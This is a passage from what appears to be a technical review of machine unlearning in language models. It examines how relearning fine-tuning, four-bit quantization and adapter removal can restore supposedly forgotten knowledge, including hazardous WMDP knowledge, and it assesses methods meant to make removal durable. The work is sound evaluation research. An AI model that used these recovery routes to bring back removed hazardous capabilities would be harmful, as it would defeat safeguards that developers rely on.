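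Even with good metrics, combining them is a problem. As late as July 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* described the field as lacking a unified standard. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52. GD came last with 0.009 because its privacy score was only 0.003. With an arithmetic mean of the same scores, GD would come second at 0.59 and RMU fourth at 0.53. The retrained reference model gets only 0.58 on the harmonic mean, because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model forgets more than the reference does.

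## How much forgotten knowledge returns when the weights change?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change them by training the model further, storing the weights at lower precision, or deleting a separately stored adapter. Developers do all three for ordinary reasons, so forgotten knowledge can return without an attacker.

### Separating recovery from new learning

If the brief training in a relearning test includes the tested facts, a correct answer may only show that the model learned the fact again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that are independent of them. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, doesn't help a model guess the year of an unrelated one. If training on some facts brings back the others, the others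 were probably still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, this training recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

This kind of recovery makes sense if unlearning damages something that all the forgotten facts share. For example, the model may have learned to answer badly whenever it recognises the subject. Training on a few facts would then repair that shared part and make the rest available again.

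Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more robust when tested on facts taught by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. TOFU's facts about invented authors are taught by fine-tuning, so resistance to relearning on TOFU would be weaker evidence of robust unlearning than the same result on WMDP, which tests knowledge from pretraining.

Independent facts don't rule out every kind of new learning, as Feng and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar TOFU authors showed. An experimenter can correct for this by giving the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference the same training, and then computing

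share recovered = (U − R) / (O − R),

where U, R and O are the accuracies of the unlearned model, the reference and the original on the held-out facts. If they score 75%, 55% and 90%, the share is 20/35, or 57%. Dividing 75 by 90 would give 83% and overstate the recovery.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses relearning to classify forgetting by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses too, and reversible if relearning brings accuracy on the forget set back to about its original level. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

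The main experiments make Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. The model receives either one deletion request or a series of up to 100. Relearning is a brief fine-tuning run on no more data than the forget set contains. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B after 100 requests. Accuracy seems to be the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. It was originally 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

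| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

All three unlearned models are useless, and it is hard to tell from their accuracy alone that two of them will recover completely. The number of unlearning requests also affects recovery. With gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.1% to zero on GSM8K's word problems after either six or 100 requests. Relearning restored 77.8% after six requests and nothing after 100.

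A single unlearning request did less damage, and relearning mostly reversed it. Two of the six methods returned to about 77% on the forget set. Xu and colleagues describe the loss on the retain set as modest, at 2–5%, but in their results plain gradient ascent lost 11.5 to 16 points.

The main relearning runs train on the forget set itself, a weakness that Deeb and Roger's design avoids. One model reached 83.8% after relearning, 4.9 points above the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens useful features. A simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the text used to test it. Giving the original model the same extra training would show how much of the rise is due to unlearning.

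The irreversible cases are also less certain than they look, because relearning at the highest learning rate can itself damage a model. After six unlearning requests with gradient difference (GD) at 3 × 10⁻⁵, Yi-6B was nearly intact, with 77.0% accuracy on the forget set and 64.0% on the retain set. Relearning lowered these to 61.6% and 54.4%, when it should have left them unchanged or raised them. In another run at the same rate, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 72.8% after unlearning to 42.9% after relearning.

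The paper lists one learning rate for both unlearning and relearning, so the model unlearned at the highest rate was apparently also relearned at the highest rate. The model that stayed at 2.1% may be unable to recover the knowledge at this budget. But unlearning should be called "irreversible" only if a reasonable search over relearning settings fails to restore the knowledge, and testing a single setting isn't enough to show that.

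### Which data bring the knowledge back

Xu and colleagues also varied the source of the relearning data. They started with a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 0% after gradient ascent, and retrained it on different amounts of data, up to the size of that set. The table shows accuracy on the forget set after relearning.

| Amount, relative to the forget set | Forget-set data | Retain-set data | Unrelated data |
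|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The model can't learn the forgotten documents from unrelated text, so the last column comes closest to Deeb and Roger's logic. However, gradient ascent had destroyed this model's ability to predict any text, so much of the rise to 65.7% must come from the model regaining ordinary language and coding skill. A model that had never seen the forget set would also predict many of its tokens. Without that model's score for comparison, we can't tell how many of the 65.7 points depend on the documents themselves.

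General skill explains the first row less well. A tenth of the forget set restored 67.3%, while the same amount of retain-set data from the same domains restored almost nothing. So little forget-set text may have been enough because training on it directly opposes the updates that caused the damage.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* cites earlier research in which harmless text revived suppressed behaviour. It also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that similar sentence structure may matter more than a shared topic. If so, a company that lets customers fine-tune an unlearned model can't prevent recovery just by screening their data for forbidden subjects.

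### Measuring how far representations have moved

Relearning takes time, and the result depends on the settings. Xu and colleagues therefore look for signs of reversibility in the unlearned model, using four measures on the same inputs before and after unlearning:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first principal directions, the directions along which its activations vary most.
- PCA shift is the movement of the layer's average activation along the original model's first two principal directions.
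- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs the layer represents as similar to one another. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same pattern.
- Fisher information is the weight-by-weight score from which FILA builds its importance map.

The first three measures can give different results. If unlearning rotated every activation in a layer by 90 degrees in a plane containing the layer's first principal direction, PCA similarity would fall to zero, but CKA would stay at 1 because the activations would keep the same positions relative to each other. If unlearning added the same vector to every activation, PCA similarity and CKA would both stay at 1, and only the shift could detect the change.

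In the reversible runs, CKA stayed near 1 or returned there after relearning. In the irreversible runs, it stayed low and the Fisher scores shifted permanently towards smaller values, so the predictions had become less sensitive to the weights.

A single number, the mean PCA distance, summarises the shift:

distance = average over layers of √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the movements along the two directions. A layer whose average activation moves by 3 along the first and 4 along the second contributes 5. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the distance on forget-set text was 9.6 at the lowest learning rate, 11.5 at the middle one and 133.2 at the highest. It therefore distinguished the recoverable models from the unrecoverable one before any relearning took place.

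The distance works less well across methods and models. The next table uses results from the paper's own runs with 14-billion-weight Qwen3 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model and method | Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | Forget-set accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |
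| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.4 | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.5 | 30.1% | 45.2% |

On Llama-3, the model that moved less recovered less. No single distance cutoff separates full recovery from poor recovery, since a Qwen3 model recovered fully at a distance of 40 and a Llama-3 model recovered poorly at 1.3. This is partly because the distance is in raw activation units, which differ between models. The high relearning rate may also have limited recovery in both NPO models. If so, accuracy after relearning is a poor measure of what the distance should predict, and the distance may be a better predictor than the table suggests.

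The distance also measures movement along only two directions per layer. ReGLU's penalty pushes its updates away from the 128 strongest directions in the retain set's outputs. A small distance on retained text could therefore mainly show that the penalty had worked, and it would not show whether the forgotten facts were gone.

To explain why some damage lasts, Xu and colleagues compare small and large changes to successive layers. If unlearning adds E₁ to W₁ and E₂ to W₂, the combined change is

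(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) − W₂W₁ = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁.

With both weights equal to 1 and both changes equal to −0.1, the first two terms add up to −0.2 and the last is only 0.01. With changes of −1, the first two add up to −2 and the last is 1. The paper argues that when these product terms build up across many layers, the damage becomes persistent. This is an intuition, not a proof. Reversing the sign of both matrices is also a large change, but it leaves their product unchanged.

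### RMU, rerouting and the low-rank methods

Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on RMU, UnDIAL and PDU. UnDIAL trains a model on an adjusted version of its own output probabilities, and PDU is the constrained method that competed with BLADE. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.9% → 79.8% | 58.6% → 64.6% |
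| RMU | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.1% → 78.5% | 38.5% → 63.8% |
| RMU | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3% → 45.5% | 5.1% → 56.8% |
| UnDIAL | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9% → 61.3% | 18.4% → 60.2% |
| PDU | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% → 41.2% | 4.8% → 54.9% |

At the two lower rates, RMU's forgetting was fully reversible. This is consistent with RMU's method, which displaces activations at one point in the model and leaves later blocks unchanged. At the highest rate, relearning restored the RMU model to 87% of its original accuracy on the retain set but only 58% on the forget set. This is closer to a lasting, selective loss than anything gradient ascent achieved. But unlearning had first reduced accuracy on the retain set to 5.1%, so the model became usable only after relearning.

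An earlier paper, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), compared RMU, representation rerouting and several other methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge, and found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. Rerouting trains a low-rank adapter, so the result is also some evidence about low-rank updates, although rerouting chooses its directions very differently from ReGLU.

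Xiao and colleagues did not run a relearning test on ReGLU, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* does not report one for UUE. It does report a membership-inference test in which UUE scored better than every baseline, but this kind of score is a poor guide to recoverable knowledge. In the Yi-6B run that ended at 2.1% accuracy, a similar membership score rose after relearning to 74.5, above the original model's 70.8. The model had regained a statistical trace of the forget set but not the ability to predict it.

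Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE, their LoRA method, and report that it resists rephrased questions, jailbreaks and optimised prompts but is vulnerable to further training on the original forget data. They think BLADE changes the model only just enough to remove the forget set's traces from its outputs. BLADE's cap on uncertainty removes any pressure to change the model further, so the cap that limits damage may also make the forgetting easier to reverse.

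ReGLU's published settings suggest a similar risk. On WMDP's biology questions, its best run with GD took 100 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Adam normally moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so if the run used Adam, no entry of B moved by much more than 0.001. The columns of B start with length one, so a typical entry in a layer with 4,096 outputs starts at 1/64, or about 0.016. Training would therefore have changed B by roughly 6% at most.

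If the implementation scales ReGLU's starting matrices correctly, they leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the unlearned weights can't be far from the original ones. A small change can still remove a fact, so this calculation doesn't show that ReGLU would fail, but it does make the missing test important.

TOFU could be used to test cleanly whether relearning some forgotten facts brings back others. Its 10% forget set covers 20 authors, so an experimenter could relearn 16 of them, test the 80 questions about the other four, and repeat the test with different groups of four. The retrained reference model already exists and can serve as a control. For pretraining knowledge, the same design would need a set of hazardous facts that don't imply one another.

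### Rounding away an update

Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed values, which saves memory. Four bits allow 16 values. Suppose they run from −0.40 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and a weight starts at 0.112, which rounds to 0.10. If unlearning lowers the weight to 0.106, it still rounds to 0.10, and the quantized model loses that part of the update. If unlearning lowers the weight to 0.07, it rounds to 0.05, so the quantized weight changes too.

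Rounding erases most small changes to the weights but enlarges the few that cross a rounding boundary. For example, lowering a weight from 0.127 to 0.121 moves its rounded value from 0.15 to 0.10, more than eight times the intended change.

Developers use low learning rates and retain losses to keep the unlearned model close to the original, but the rounding in quantization removes small updates. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that, with unlearning methods that try to preserve utility, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after four-bit quantization.

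Xu and colleagues found that four-bit quantization recovered no forgotten knowledge, but they tested it on a gradient-ascent model with 0% accuracy, whose activations had already moved a long way. Rephrased prompts, a jailbreak and worked examples also left that model's accuracy at or below 0.03%. These results show that light interventions can't repair a badly damaged model, but quantization could still restore knowledge in a model that unlearning has barely changed.

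*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes using LoRA to make unlearning survive quantization. It argues that full fine-tuning often spreads unlearning across weight changes too small to survive, while adapters can concentrate it into larger ones. The paper compares four-bit versions of Llama-2-7B on MUSE, where the ideal privacy leakage score is zero.

| Four-bit result | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
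|---|---|---|
| Utility on the novels, NPO with a retain loss | 50.17 | 58.10 |
| Utility on the news articles, gradient ascent with a retain loss | 40.06 | 44.82 |
| Privacy leakage on the novels, gradient ascent with a retain term on output probabilities | −25.68 | −5.86 |

The first two rows measure how much wanted knowledge the quantized model keeps, so they aren't evidence that LoRA prevents forgotten knowledge from returning. The third row is more relevant because the leakage moves much closer to a retrained model's, while the models' recall of the novels stays near zero. These are the paper's most favourable examples, and they come from one base model.

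Low rank alone doesn't protect an update from rounding during quantization. Once a developer merges BA into W, the product usually changes every entry of the matrix, and each change has to be large enough to survive the rounding. LoRA runs normally use higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, which may account for much of LoRA's advantage under quantization. ReGLU's small steps on WMDP could remove that advantage. Xiao and colleagues did not quantize their models, and UUE's evaluation has no quantization test either.

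A developer could avoid the problem by quantizing only the frozen weights and keeping the adapter separate at higher precision. This protects the update from rounding, but someone can then remove the adapter file.

### Removing or merging the adapter

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* states that deleting UUE's added matrix U restores the original computation exactly. BLADE's separate adapters can be removed in the same way. This is convenient if only the developer controls the files, but a model released in this form still contains all the knowledge it was meant to forget.

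ReGLU and FILA, by contrast, subtract the adapter's starting content from the frozen weights, so deleting the adapter would not restore the original model. In the earlier FILA example, it would leave [[0, 0], [0, 3]] instead of the original [[2, 0], [0, 3]]. In ReGLU's frozen base, the output of every adapted layer lacks its components along 32 directions. Such a model would probably work badly, though Xiao and colleagues do not report testing it.

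This offers limited protection. The adapter holds the part of the original that is missing from the altered base, and training on WMDP changed B only slightly, so someone who receives both the altered base and the trained adapter still has most of the original content. Removing the adapter also wouldn't be enough to count the altered base as unlearned, because RILA selects directions with high energy on the forget set rather than the facts themselves.

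Merging removes the separate file in all these cases. The UUE paper keeps its matrix U separate, but U multiplies the output of a linear layer, so a developer could fold it into that layer's weights. Merging doesn't make an edit erase information, though. UUE pushes forget-set representations towards their opposites, and reversing a vector keeps all the information in it. If U turns (3, 1) into (3, −1), later layers may fail to use the result, but no information about the input is lost. U removes information at that layer only if it maps different representations to the same output.

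### Attempts at durable removal

Xu and colleagues tested whether WAGLE, which updates only the weights it estimates to be most influential, produces lasting forgetting. They combined it with GD and ran 50 unlearning requests on Yi-6B. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. In a similar test on Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 49.8%.

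They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is needed. They tested relearning only with unrelated text or retain-set text, which had restored knowledge much more slowly than forget-set text in the gradient-ascent experiment. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough for recovery, but they don't report that test for WAGLE. The Yi-6B model also lost 14.1 points on the retain set, which hardly fits their own definition of non-catastrophic forgetting. Still, the result is encouraging evidence that choosing which weights to change can affect how long forgetting lasts.

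*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025) starts from the same idea as ReGLU, that an update should avoid directions shared with other knowledge, but applies it to gradients. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the output gradient g multiplied by the input xᵀ. The method, CIR, finds the common directions of both vectors and removes them before computing the update:

update ∝ (g − common part of g)(x − common part of x)ᵀ.

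If x = (3, 1) and the first axis is common to most text, filtering leaves (0, 1). The update then depends on what is specific to the fact. NSRU limits the inputs in a similar way and ReGLU penalises outputs, but CIR filters on both the input and output sides.

The CIR paper argues that ordinary unlearning fails because it breaks representations that are too general, which fine-tuning soon restores. It reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy on hazardous facts, measured after a relearning attack, at least 30 times as much as circuit breakers, the best baseline, and disrupted general performance about a thirtieth as much. Unlearning took under three GPU-seconds per fact, or less than 50 minutes for 1,000 facts.

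Those ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If a baseline lowers post-attack accuracy by 0.2 points, a method that lowers it by six points is 30 times better but may still leave most of the knowledge in place. Even so, CIR is the most relevant of these methods to ReGLU, because its results suggest that representation guidance could make forgetting last longer as well as limit damage. Testing ReGLU and CIR with the same relearning test would show whether ReGLU's choice of directions also makes forgetting last longer.

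Invariance training addresses ordinary fine-tuning after release. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a term of the form

λ‖∇L_task‖²,

where the gradient measures how strongly a later task would pull on the unlearned model. A smaller gradient means that training on the task has less reason to move the model away from its unlearned state. The paper reports better resistance than NPO and RMU on WMDP and MUSE after fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics and sentiment analysis, including tasks it didn't use during unlearning. The extra gradients add to the cost of every unlearning step. Resistance to harmless tasks is also a weaker result than resistance to someone who trains on the forgotten material.

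*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt tests based on outputs. The study trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted data. Even when the imitation was close, a little fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability, much faster than the imitated model learned it. TOFU's forget quality rewards this kind of resemblance, so even a perfect score for ReGLU would not show that the facts had been removed from the model's weights.

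The same paper found that training a new, randomly initialised student on the unlearned model's outputs gives much more durable results. The student learns the behaviour it sees and never receives the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights. To save compute, the proposed method, UNDO, partly damages a copy of the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × noise.

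The damaged copy is then trained to imitate the unlearned model. At α = 0 the copy keeps everything, including any hidden knowledge, while a larger α destroys more, so the copy needs more training to recover.

On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's strongest setting was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. But for a large model, 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining is far too much for each deletion request. UNDO also changes every weight, so a developer who chose low-rank adapters to save compute and memory would lose both savings.
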